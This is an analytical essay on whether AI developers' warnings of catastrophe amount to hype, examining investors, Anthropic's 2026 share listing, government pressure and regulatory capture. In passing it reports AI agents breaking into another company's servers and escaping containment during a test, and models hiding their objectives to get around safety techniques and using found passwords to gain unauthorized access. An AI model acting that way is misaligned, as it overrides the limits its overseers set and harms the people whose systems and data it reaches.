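Academic writers have used both versions. Sharma kept to the original and warned campaigners against crediting broken products with power. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, took apart the excitement over ChatGPT and identified talk of apocalypse as one of the things that built it, alongside the spectacle of a battle between technology giants. The seller's version appears most fully in Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, a November paper that doesn't cite Vinsel. In an ordinary moral panic, they argue, outsiders exaggerate the threat from some despised group. In the panic over AI, the executives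 who sell the product do the exaggerating, since saying that it could destroy civilization "implicitly certifies its immense power." They think protesters then make matters worse by treating AI as a single, nearly unstoppable thing. (Luccioni belongs to a group that studies the environmental costs of AI, which is one of the subjects she thinks the alarm crowds out.)

This change of meaning leaves out Vinsel's complaint that critics had trusted a press release when they should have looked for evidence. A developer that tests its own models may exaggerate, but it hasn't been taken in by someone else's inflated claim. Today, Vinsel's description best fits outsiders who repeat Dario Amodei's forecasts without asking how he could know.

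### The argument in steps

Critics have mostly made the case in journalism and interviews. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) noted that hardly any scholarly work develops the opposition to extinction warnings rigorously. Applied to developers, the criti-hype argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A warning of catastrophe presupposes that AI has certain abilities, or soon will.
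2. AI doesn't have those abilities and isn't about to acquire them.
3. People who hear the warning become more likely to believe that it does or will.
4. So the warning depends on an inflated claim and helps to spread it, which makes it criti-hype.

Many critics add that developers give the warnings because they profit from the inflated belief. The four steps don't require this motive, since an honest person can pass on an inflated claim. A warning given cynically can also turn out to be true.

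Most of the developers' warnings do assume highly capable AI. The swarm of agents in Amodei's essay would have to break into computers, spread and work together. Luccioni and LaCroix say that utopian and apocalyptic forecasts share a more basic assumption, that models keep getting better as companies make them larger. They write at length about the energy and water this growth uses, but offer much less to suggest that it has stopped improving the models.

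Some warnings, though, don't flatter the product, so they can't be criti-hype. One example is a warning that if an army put an unreliable model in charge of weapons, the model's mistakes could kill a great many people.

The claim that warnings make listeners believe the technology is powerful is plausible, but it matters only if the belief is false. Warning people about a dog that bites makes them believe the dog is dangerous, but that isn't hype, because the belief is true. So the argument depends mainly on its second step, that AI lacks the abilities in question and won't soon get them. The limits of today's models are not enough to establish this, because most of the warnings are about later models.

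### What happened to the things people called hype

In early 2023 the economist Gary Smith and the technology consultant Jeffrey Funk argued that chatbots were a bubble that, in Futurism's summary, would burst to reveal "a whole lot of smoke and mirrors." Later that year, just after Amazon agreed to invest billions in Anthropic, New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, published a commentary on the same theme. *It's time to admit 'we're in an AI bubble'* argued that AI wasn't developing nearly as fast as the announcements suggested, and told readers to enjoy the wave of hype and investment because it wouldn't last.

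These judgments were wrong about the technology, whether or not investors have paid too much for it. To get into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI's agents had to complete a series of steps that each had to work, which they could not have done if their abilities were an illusion. Even Luccioni and LaCroix don't dispute the break-in. They object that calling the agents "rogue" and "autonomous" presented OpenAI's security failure as a quirk of the technology, when ordinary law on negligence or product safety could deal with it. That is a serious point about blame, but it assumes that the agents were capable of the break-in.

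Luccioni and LaCroix also cite a study in which software developers expected AI tools to speed up their work by 24% but took 19% longer with them. The study is a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own productivity. But it used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

The record on jobs is more mixed. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania forecast how many jobs language models would affect. Vinsel saw "little reason to believe" the forecast, partly because an earlier one based on the same government database seemed to be failing. By 2026 American employers had named AI as a reason for more than 100,000 job cuts in the year, according to figures that Luccioni and LaCroix report. That is a small number in a workforce of well over 150 million, and an employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. The effect on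 employment now appears real, but far smaller than the disappearance of whole occupations.

Vinsel also dismissed the idea that ChatGPT was only a few steps from artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. That idea is hard to judge because people define AGI so differently. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft once defined it as AI that earns at least $100 billion in profits. Altman's claim about eclipsing three revolutions hasn't come true, but he didn't say when it would.

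The skeptics' best record is with systems meant to read or predict people. In September 2023 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told Semafor, in *The Princeton researchers calling out AI snake oil*, that most AI snake oil was in predictive AI, not in generative AI such as chatbots. By snake oil he meant products that don't work at all, as distinct from products that fall short of their publicity. Sharma makes this kind of objection to emotion recognition. If faces don't reliably show what people feel, better software can't reliably identify feelings from a picture, and progress in language models doesn't change that.

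A handful of examples can't show how often the charge of hype is right, but the critics did well when they argued that a task was impossible in principle and badly when they argued that language models were a trick or had nearly reached their limit. The developers who warn of catastrophe build language models, so anyone who rejected their warnings in 2023 because chatbots were only autocomplete now needs a different reason. Vinsel's own standard requires this. In a later essay, quoted in Petit Fours' *On curiosity, critical affects, and AIxHealth* (2025), he wrote that criticism of technology "is only compelling if it starts from a realistic picture" of the world.

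### Why a capable AI need not be a catastrophic one

Greater ability makes a catastrophe more plausible but doesn't show that one is likely. For Amodei's swarm to take over the internet, agents would have to break in, keep running after people noticed them, reach new machines faster than defenders could clean the old ones, and have some aim, their own or a criminal's, that kept them going. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that agents can break in and that a leading company failed to contain them during a test, but it doesn't establish whether they could meet the other conditions. Even hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would fall short of mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

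New abilities should raise a skeptic's estimate of the risk, but only up to a point. Suppose a skeptic in 2023 saw a 10% chance that AI would acquire the abilities a catastrophe requires, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it did. (Both numbers are invented.) The overall risk was then 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If the abilities arrive, the first number becomes 100% and the risk rises to 5%. This tenfold increase would justify much stronger precautions, but the skeptic should still think a catastrophe probably won't happen. Any further increase has to come from evidence about the second number, such as how models behave when nobody is watching or how well people can shut them down.

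Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor already held a similar position in 2023. They were confident that AI posed no existential risk, but they didn't think generative AI was fake, and Narayanan had built a ChatGPT voice interface for his toddler.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave one reason for such confidence. According to Schneier on Security, he expected the dangers to come gradually enough for people to see them and change course. The break-ins in the summer of 2026 fit his view in one respect, since they were small, companies disclosed them, and the world paid attention. Amodei looked at the same incidents and concluded that something much larger could follow within six to twelve months. The two disagree about how quickly small failures lead to large ones and whether institutions can react in time, and testing what models can do won't resolve that.

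### Overselling a product that works

Critics can reasonably reply that a product can work very well and still be oversold, and that a record of success makes overselling easier.

Belsunces Gonçalves calls the AI version of this "deep hype." Ordinary hype collapses when what it promised doesn't arrive soon, but deep hype promises or threatens a transformation of civilization at some undefined time, which makes the claim "nearly impossible to verify in the present." The visible progress of chatbots also lends credibility to much larger claims about AGI that it doesn't support. He argues that forecasts make AGI seem close enough to justify investment now but never so close that anyone can call it late. In September 2024, for instance, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days is about five and a half years and five thousand is nearly fourteen,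 so the forecast can't be proved wrong for years. Belsunces Gonçalves sees extinction warnings as part of the same pattern. They capture attention and make technology leaders look like ethical guardians of the future.

The Hugging Face break-in doesn't undermine this reply, because the reply doesn't depend on AI being weak. But it applies to some warnings much better than to others. The extinction statement of 2023 gave no date, mechanism or probability, and it is hard to think of anything that could have shown it to be wrong. Amodei's forecast of September 2026 is easier to test. If agents haven't come close to taking over the internet by September 2027, people can fairly ask him why. However, he wrote only that this could happen, and if it doesn't, he can credit the precautions. A company's report that its agents broke into a named organization on a particular occasion is hardly vague.

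Vagueness isn't proof of exaggeration either, since a sincere person who is unsure when or how a disaster might happen will also be imprecise. People who plan for pandemics, for example, can't give the date of the next one. Belsunces Gonçalves's theory is also hard to test. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that larger models perform better, and ChatGPT's success reinforced the claim. He says this "blurred the line between fiction and fact" and fed the hype. If failed forecasts count as hype and successful ones feed it, no result could count against his theory.

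Developers could answer much of the criticism by naming the ability they fear, a test that would detect it and a date by which they expect it. Outsiders could then check whether they had exaggerated. A developer that keeps its warnings vague when it could make them precise gives critics fair reason to suspect hype, even if its products are excellent.

### Bad motives and false claims

Whether developers warn of catastrophe because they profit from it is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous. Rejecting a claim simply because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. People at Google, for example, disagree about the danger. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, took nearly the opposite view in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, written with Richards and colleagues, which argued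 that concentrating on extinction may keep people from dealing with AI's disruptive effects today. If a stake in Google made both men's claims false, the danger would have to be both real and illusory.

A bad motive can remove a reason to believe a claim. If a burglar-alarm salesman says your back door is unlocked, you can check it yourself, so his commission makes no difference. But if he says burglars have been asking about your street, you have only his word, and his commission is a reason to doubt it. Developers make both kinds of claim. Hugging Face can inspect its own servers, but outsiders often have to trust a company's account of what an unreleased model did in an internal test, and the company's motives then matter a great deal.

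Defenders of the warnings sometimes make the same mistake in reverse, treating a defense of the speaker's motives as proof of the danger. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) considers the charge that Elon Musk talked about the risk to increase sales. It replies that Musk had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation, so the conspiracy theory "ultimately falls flat." But Musk might have had a commercial motive before anyone accused him of one. The donation is only weak evidence of his sincerity, given his wealth, and it is no evidence about what AI will do.

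Critics of the warnings also have things to sell. Doctorow was promoting a book when he spoke to Salon (2026), which said the book tells readers to stop repeating talking points such as the claim that AI will someday be smarter than humans. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna discussed their book, *The AI Con*, with KQED and said the industry's talk of a technology that can do everything came from its search for money, first from research funders and the military and later from venture capitalists. Vinsel has been unusually frank about the incentives on his own side. According to Neil Selwyn's summary for the National Education Policy Center, *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that academic critics chase "barely existing" technologies and neglect ordinary suffering. Selwyn added that writing about whatever is being hyped can quickly bring a researcher citations, book contracts and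 grants.

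## Do warnings of catastrophe earn AI companies money or cost them?

In February 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the investor Nikhil Kamath on a podcast, "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest." He also said that calling your own models dangerous is "not an effective marketing strategy" (Angelo 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). If he is right, his warnings come close to testimony against interest, and they are much better evidence of what he believes than they would be if Anthropic profited from them.

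We can't just take his word for it, since an executive who says that honesty is costing him money is asking for extra trust, and trust is worth money. But outsiders can check this claim more easily than his sincerity, because investors, customers and governments leave records of how they treat a company. A single warning reaches all three groups, and they may react differently.

### Investors

Critics who call the warnings advertising usually mean advertising to investors, and the timing fits their theory. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, just as warnings of extinction became famous.

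Torben Swoboda and colleagues, who cite that figure in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), found no evidence that the warnings caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the resulting rush to build AI made people worry. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so his employer has a stake in the answer. But their point about ChatGPT doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, because investment and alarm would have risen together whether or not either contributed to the other. For the same reason, the figures can't rule out that the warnings also attracted some of the money, and Swoboda and colleagues didn't test whether they did.

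Investors can also learn what AI does by looking at products. In the same month as Amodei's podcast interview, Anthropic released tools for sales, finance and other office work. According to Angelo, this set off a trillion-dollar selloff in software shares because investors speculated that AI would make much existing software obsolete, though explanations of why a market fell are always partly guesswork. They could speculate about this without any warning of extinction. A warning probably adds more when a company is raising money for future models, because investors have no product to look at yet.

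Even investors who believe an AI company's warning of extinction have little financial reason to avoid its shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share in the company and a government bond will each be worth $100 if all goes well. A 20% chance of extinction lowers the expected value of both to $80, because investors would not be alive to use either, so the share is still as good a purchase as the bond. A 20% chance of a hacking disaster that bankrupts the company but leaves everyone alive would lower the share's expected value to $80 and leave the bond's at $100.

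So an investor who thinks only about returns should worry more about Amodei's swarm of agents than about the end of humanity. This matters for judging the testimony, because the most dramatic warnings give shareholders the least reason to sell, unless the warnings also make strict laws more likely.

### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, two months after Amodei's essay on slowing down. The shares began trading on November 19. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had priced them at $83 and that trading opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

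These buyers could read on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the company must balance their financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The warnings didn't keep Anthropic from finding buyers.

A first-day jump shows that the offer price was lower than some buyers would pay. This also happens to companies that have never warned of catastrophe, so the jump doesn't show whether the warnings helped. Amodei's views had also been public for years, and any effect they had on the company's value was probably already reflected in the $83.

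SpaceX is a poor comparison. It competes with Anthropic in AI and raised nearly as much money with a less alarming filing, but it also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. The two companies differ in too many ways for their listings to show how warnings affect the amount a company raises.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists can do better with an event study. They would measure how the price moves just after a new warning, subtract the movement of similar shares over the same hours, and treat the remainder as the market's reaction to the warning. But companies often warn and sell at the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in September, so the share price reflects both pieces of news.

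### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a document describing its business and the risks it faces. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's.

However, the length of a risk section is a poor measure of alarm. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600, but the quantum computing company Quantinuum's was 50,400 words and did not suggest that the company might endanger humanity. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business problems, such as the risk of committing to pay for more computing than its customers want.

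Anthropic's warnings about its own technology were unusual. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also said that its models were getting better at getting around some safety techniques, sometimes by concealing their objectives, and that this could make it harder to measure whether they behave as intended. It doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

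Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed personal information. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Amodei has been blunter in public, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. He takes extinction by AI very seriously, so he would notice such an omission and might also exaggerate it. Mills called the filing unusually candid, but she was comparing it with other companies' filings,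 while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere, so they may both be right.

Anthropic toned down the fear of extinction in its filing, whose readers were deciding whether to buy shares. That would be an odd choice if the company thought such fear raised its value, although lawyers may have influenced the wording more than strategists did. The founders did link danger to power in their letter to prospective shareholders, writing of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good." They also presented the listing as a step toward reducing the risks. This sales pitch combines power with responsibility and puts little emphasis on extinction.

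### Why a company lists its risks

Securities law gives companies a selfish reason to disclose dangers. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its registration statement misstated something important or left out something important that it should have included. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If the share price later collapses, the company will want to show that it had warned buyers about what went wrong.

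This encourages long lists of risks, since shareholders who lose money have little basis for complaining that the company warned too much. Amodei's public statements increased the pressure to include catastrophe. He had said that AI might well destroy the world, so if the filing had left that risk out, future plaintiffs could have quoted him against the company.

Before the filing, the website The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would recast talk of extinction as risks of regulation, reputational damage and liability, because securities law treats losing money as the worst thing that can happen to an investor. Anthropic often did this, but it also wrote of extinction literally. In one example of the recasting, it warned that its models might improve faster than its safety measures, which could bring "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and hurt the business.

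A general warning that protects the company from lawsuits is not testimony against interest, even when it sounds like a confession. Anyone unpersuaded by Amodei's essays has little reason to be persuaded by a milder version in the filing. The account of the four models deserves more credit because it describes particular events, and the company could be sued if the description were false. Disclosing these events also had a legal advantage, because American courts have sometimes found it misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. That advantage gave the company no reason to invent incidents, since it applies only to real ones.

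### Customers and employees

A frightening warning might impress customers or put them off, but there isn't much sign of either in Anthropic's sales. According to Mowshowitz, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which counted as a slowdown. He blamed the slowdown mainly on Anthropic's models having fallen behind OpenAI's in practical quality. He also mentioned worries about how one Anthropic model retained customers' data, but he didn't mention fear of catastrophe.

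We can learn only a little from those figures, because Amodei published his essay with less than three weeks left in the quarter. Mowshowitz also made an informed guess about customers' reasons rather than surveying them. Researchers could separate the two possible reactions with an experiment. They would show some corporate buyers an ordinary description of an AI product and others the same description with a warning from its maker, then ask both groups how capable the product seemed and whether they would buy it. Buyers who saw the warning might well rate the product as more capable but be less willing to buy it.

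Warnings might also earn a company a reputation for care. The Associated Press story published by ABC News suggested that after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, Anthropic and OpenAI saw a chance to promote their safety work and present themselves as cautious leaders, just when they needed capital. The companies did promote that work, but it is harder to say whether doing so won them any customers. At least one very large customer, the US Department of Defense, wanted Anthropic to be less restrictive.

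Recruitment may be a better reason to warn. A researcher who fears AI will presumably prefer an employer who shares the fear, and few people can do this work, so even a slight advantage in hiring them would be valuable. Many of Anthropic's employees are worried, but that doesn't show that the company's warnings attracted them. They may have joined because of its founders, its pay or its research, and some may have become worried after they arrived.

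Employees who take the danger seriously can also be a liability. Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic and called for a pause, even though its chief executive talks about catastrophe more than almost anyone else in the industry. The resignation brought the company the sort of attention that companies try to avoid before a listing.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of harms. The complaint is an allegation, and even if true, it is compatible with the critics' view, because a company might be happy for its chief executive to speak of extinction in general terms but fear an engineer describing a recent failed test.

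### Attention to present harms

Some critics say that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They registered their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits, and then answered questions about how much various risks concerned them.

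Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about the harms AI does now. The study assigned headlines at random, so it provides evidence of cause and effect, which is rare in this dispute.

The survey evidence is only a partial answer, however. Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, complained that existential risk was again pushing aside military AI in public debate. People can keep worrying about an issue such as surveillance even after newspapers stop writing about it and legislators stop holding hearings. Reading some headlines in a survey is also quite different from seeing months of news coverage.

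Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings) and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. The distraction argument would lead us to expect the opposite. They also cite an earlier analysis which found that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while talk of extinction increased. One governor's decisions can't settle the matter, and interest in AI ethics might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. But critics who say that the warnings protect companies from scrutiny over present harms have yet to produce comparable evidence.

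The experiments suggest that warning of catastrophe is a poor way for a company to distract people. If catastrophic headlines add a new fear without reducing existing ones, the company frightens the public more and still faces its existing critics.

### Who gets the blame

Atal Ahmadzai, a contributor to Foreign Policy In Focus, sees another way the warnings might benefit AI companies. In *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), he argues that talk of AI "going rogue" adds to the technology's mystique and shields the company from responsibility. Like Luccioni and LaCroix, he objects to how the industry described the Hugging Face break-in, and he thinks it should have explained flawed procedures and excessive ambition instead.

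This is a reasonable complaint about how companies describe accidents. But to show that companies gain from such descriptions, Ahmadzai would need evidence that people blamed OpenAI less because of the description, and he doesn't supply any. He observes that such language could protect a company and concludes that companies use it for that purpose.

Warnings would probably cost a developer money in court. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. A developer that has spent years predicting that its models might escape control will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen an escape. But the developer faces this cost only if something goes badly wrong, so legal exposure deters executives from issuing warnings less than it first appears to.

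### The government

The clearest penalties have come from Washington. President Trump has called the talk of danger a hoax, and in September he mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel." Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its public positions and its executives' statements had drawn criticism from influential politicians. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company feared that this might lead to investigations, selectively applied rules, and worse treatment over government contracts or staff visas. Anthropic nevertheless said it expected to keep speaking out.

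Trump attacked the warnings directly, so his hostility to them can't be a coincidence. But his insults don't show that Anthropic lost money, and the company had the usual legal reasons to put every conceivable form of retaliation in its filing. Evidence of a financial cost has to come from what the government did.

The Trump administration's most damaging action against Anthropic began with a disagreement over contracts. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labeled the company a security risk. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right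 to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing. According to Nolan, the company warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

So taking a public position on safety can cost a company money. But Anthropic got into this fight by refusing a customer's terms over things a government might do with AI quite soon. It could have accepted the terms and kept warning about extinction. The case is good evidence about what it costs a company to restrict its product, but weaker evidence about what it costs to predict catastrophe.

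### The withdrawal in June

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it didn't let them return until July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). This was alarming for a company preparing to go public. Roytburg (2026) stated the risk in her headline, "Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem: The government can shut it down."

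Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay asking for the government to have that sort of power. He wanted mandatory tests for the most advanced models and wrote that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they failed to meet high safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse him of trying to lock in his company's dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

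Amodei's essay is unlikely to have caused the government's order, since officials probably need more than two days to prepare one, although Anthropic's earlier descriptions of what its models could do may have contributed. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of one of its models, so Anthropic was not the only developer whose models worried officials. The models may have been capable enough to alarm both their makers and the government, in which case the warnings and the withdrawal had a common cause. An order or internal memo in which officials relied on Anthropic's own claims of danger would be evidence of a direct link.

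Even if Anthropic's warnings had nothing to do with this order, they put the company at risk, because an administration that wants to block a model will find it easier to justify doing so if the developer has already called such models dangerous. Anthropic listed the return of export controls among the risks in its filing. Investors evidently accepted that risk, since they paid a record sum for the shares less than five months after the models came back.

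Some politicians have come closer to agreeing with the warnings. The British politician Darren Jones wrote to the UN secretary-general and others to call for a treaty on superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A treaty might restrict Anthropic's business, but it could restrict its competitors just as much, and Amodei has himself asked for an agreement between governments.

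### Wall Street and Washington

The government's response supports Amodei's claim about commercial interest better than investors' response does. Investors were willing to buy into a company that warns of human extinction, and critics usually say the warnings are meant to attract their money. Investors may have paid more because of the warnings, though nobody has shown this. The Trump administration has been openly hostile to the warnings and has punished Anthropic for a related stand on safety. Among the groups that might reward a warning, researchers looking for a job seem to merit more attention than customers, who appear to care mostly about which model works best.

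The political risk of a warning also depends on who is in power. In 2023, when the companies' leaders signed the extinction statement, President Biden's administration was receptive to talk of danger and was setting up an agency to test models that developers voluntarily submitted. By September 2026, Amodei had lost federal business and seen the government force two of his models off the market. He could foresee that another warning would anger the president, who could hurt his company, but he gave it two months before he needed investors to buy the company's shares. This makes the 2026 warning better evidence of sincerity than his 2023 signature. How much better depends on how he expected investors to react, since they may have liked the warning.

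## Do the rules that AI companies ask for protect them from rivals?

The Trump administration has mostly made things harder for Anthropic, but a later government could adopt the rules the company has asked for. Critics think those rules would be worth a lot of money to Anthropic because smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow them. If they are right, a developer that loses some goodwill by issuing a warning could gain far more once legislators act on it.

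### How a rule can help the companies that have to obey it

The American economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, hold back substitutes for its products, fix its prices and keep out newcomers. One of Stigler's examples was the agency that regulated American airlines, which had not let any new major airline start up since 1938. The public puts up with such arrangements because each person loses only a little. A passenger who pays slightly too much for a ticket probably won't find out why, while an airline with millions of dollars at stake will hire lobbyists.

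Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more, because the competitors then have to charge higher prices or close. In a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company alleged that large mines had conspired with the miners' union to push up wages across the industry. Higher wages raised the large mines' costs too, but by less per ton of coal, because they had more machinery and needed fewer workers.

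Suppose a law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend $20 million a year on safety tests. Suppose also that one large developer has annual sales of $10 billion, while ten small ones each have annual sales of $40 million and annual profits of $10 million.

The tests cost the large developer 0.2% of its sales. They cost each small developer half of its sales and turn its profit into a $10 million loss, so all ten eventually close. If half of the $400 million a year that their customers had been spending goes to the large developer, and it keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it gains $100 million a year. After paying for its tests, it is $80 million a year better off than without the law. It would break even with a tenth of the small developers' sales.

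If the law instead exempts companies with sales below $500 million, the small developers stay in business and the large one pays $20 million without losing any rivals. A charge of 0.2% of sales would have a similar effect, since each small developer would pay only $80,000. So a law that requires safety tests may protect a large company or simply cost it money, depending on which companies it exempts and how it sets the charge.

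In his 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules find public support. The title refers to laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they objected to drinking, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, had a financial reason to keep the laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

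Nobody in Yandle's story has to lie. The Baptists meant what they said, and drinking did ruin some families. The story is harder to apply to AI because the same company, or even the same person, can be both Baptist and bootlegger.

### Cigarettes and refrigerants

Philip Morris made about half the cigarettes sold in the United States when it supported a bill to have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco. Its main competitors, Reynolds American and Lorillard, fought the bill, which opponents called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's biggest brand. They had reason to worry, because the law, which President Obama signed in June 2009, restricted advertising, and new brands need advertising more than famous ones do. It also required FDA review of new products but let most existing ones stay on sale. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group with no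 commercial stake in cigarettes, also supported the bill.

The share of American adults who smoked fell from about one in five in 2009 to about one in nine in 2022. Smoking had already been declining for decades, so the law doesn't explain the whole drop. Philip Morris's market share has slipped somewhat. Among newcomers, e-cigarette makers had the most trouble with the law, which the FDA extended to their products in 2016. In 2021 the agency refused to authorize roughly a million flavored products, many from small companies.

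DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont resisted restrictions for about a decade, but in 1986 it supported an international limit, and governments agreed on one the next year in the Montreal Protocol. CFCs had become cheap and earned little profit. DuPont was well placed to sell more expensive substitutes, which customers had no reason to buy until governments restricted CFCs.

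The treaty worked. Countries have almost stopped producing CFCs, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. But some of the profitable substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to agree in 2016 to cut those as well.

In both cases a company stood to gain from a rule against a real danger. We can't infer from these cases how common that is, because they are famous partly for this combination. Legislators also didn't have to rely on Philip Morris or DuPont for evidence of the danger, because doctors had counted the deaths from smoking, and chemists had worked out what CFCs do to ozone, long before either company supported a law. Independent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio warn about AI too, but they have no equivalent of the death rates from lung cancer.

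### The accusation and Amodei's answers

The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists sincerely feared AI. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a small cartel of AI companies and protected it from startups and free software. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and gave the example of American banking. Congress passed a reform after the crisis of 2008 that was supposed to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and the biggest banks grew bigger. (His own firm invests in the kind of startup that such a cartel would hurt.)

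In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," and he blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only wealthy companies could pay for independent testing and that a ten-person startup could not comply with complex rules. He compared Anthropic to a drug company that gets to design the approval process for generic versions of its own medicines.

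Miller also counted Amodei's support for limits on chip exports to China as part of the strategy. But he complained that the limits had led China to build a chip industry that now competes fiercely with America's, and that result wouldn't help Anthropic. He could have made a better case by pointing out that Chinese developers compete with Anthropic and need chips.

Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but he called Amodei's September plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and predicted that Anthropic would revise the proposals whenever they got in its way. He thinks Amodei has consistently asked for regulation, but only the kind that gives Anthropic an advantage over other AI companies.

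Amodei has answered the accusation several times. A week after Sacks's attack, he pointed out that California's new AI safety law, SB 53, spared companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. In a fuller answer to the investor Gavin Baker on X in 2026, he wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the leading companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors." He thinks AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power. He argued that fair institutions can spread power out again, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do.

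His claim that SB 53 completely exempts companies below the revenue limit is slightly too generous. The law excuses them from the heaviest duties, but a developer that trains a very large model still has to publish a report about it and tell the state about serious safety incidents, even if it has hardly any revenue. Few startups can afford to train such a model, but those that can are the most likely to threaten Anthropic.

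### Who would pay for each proposal

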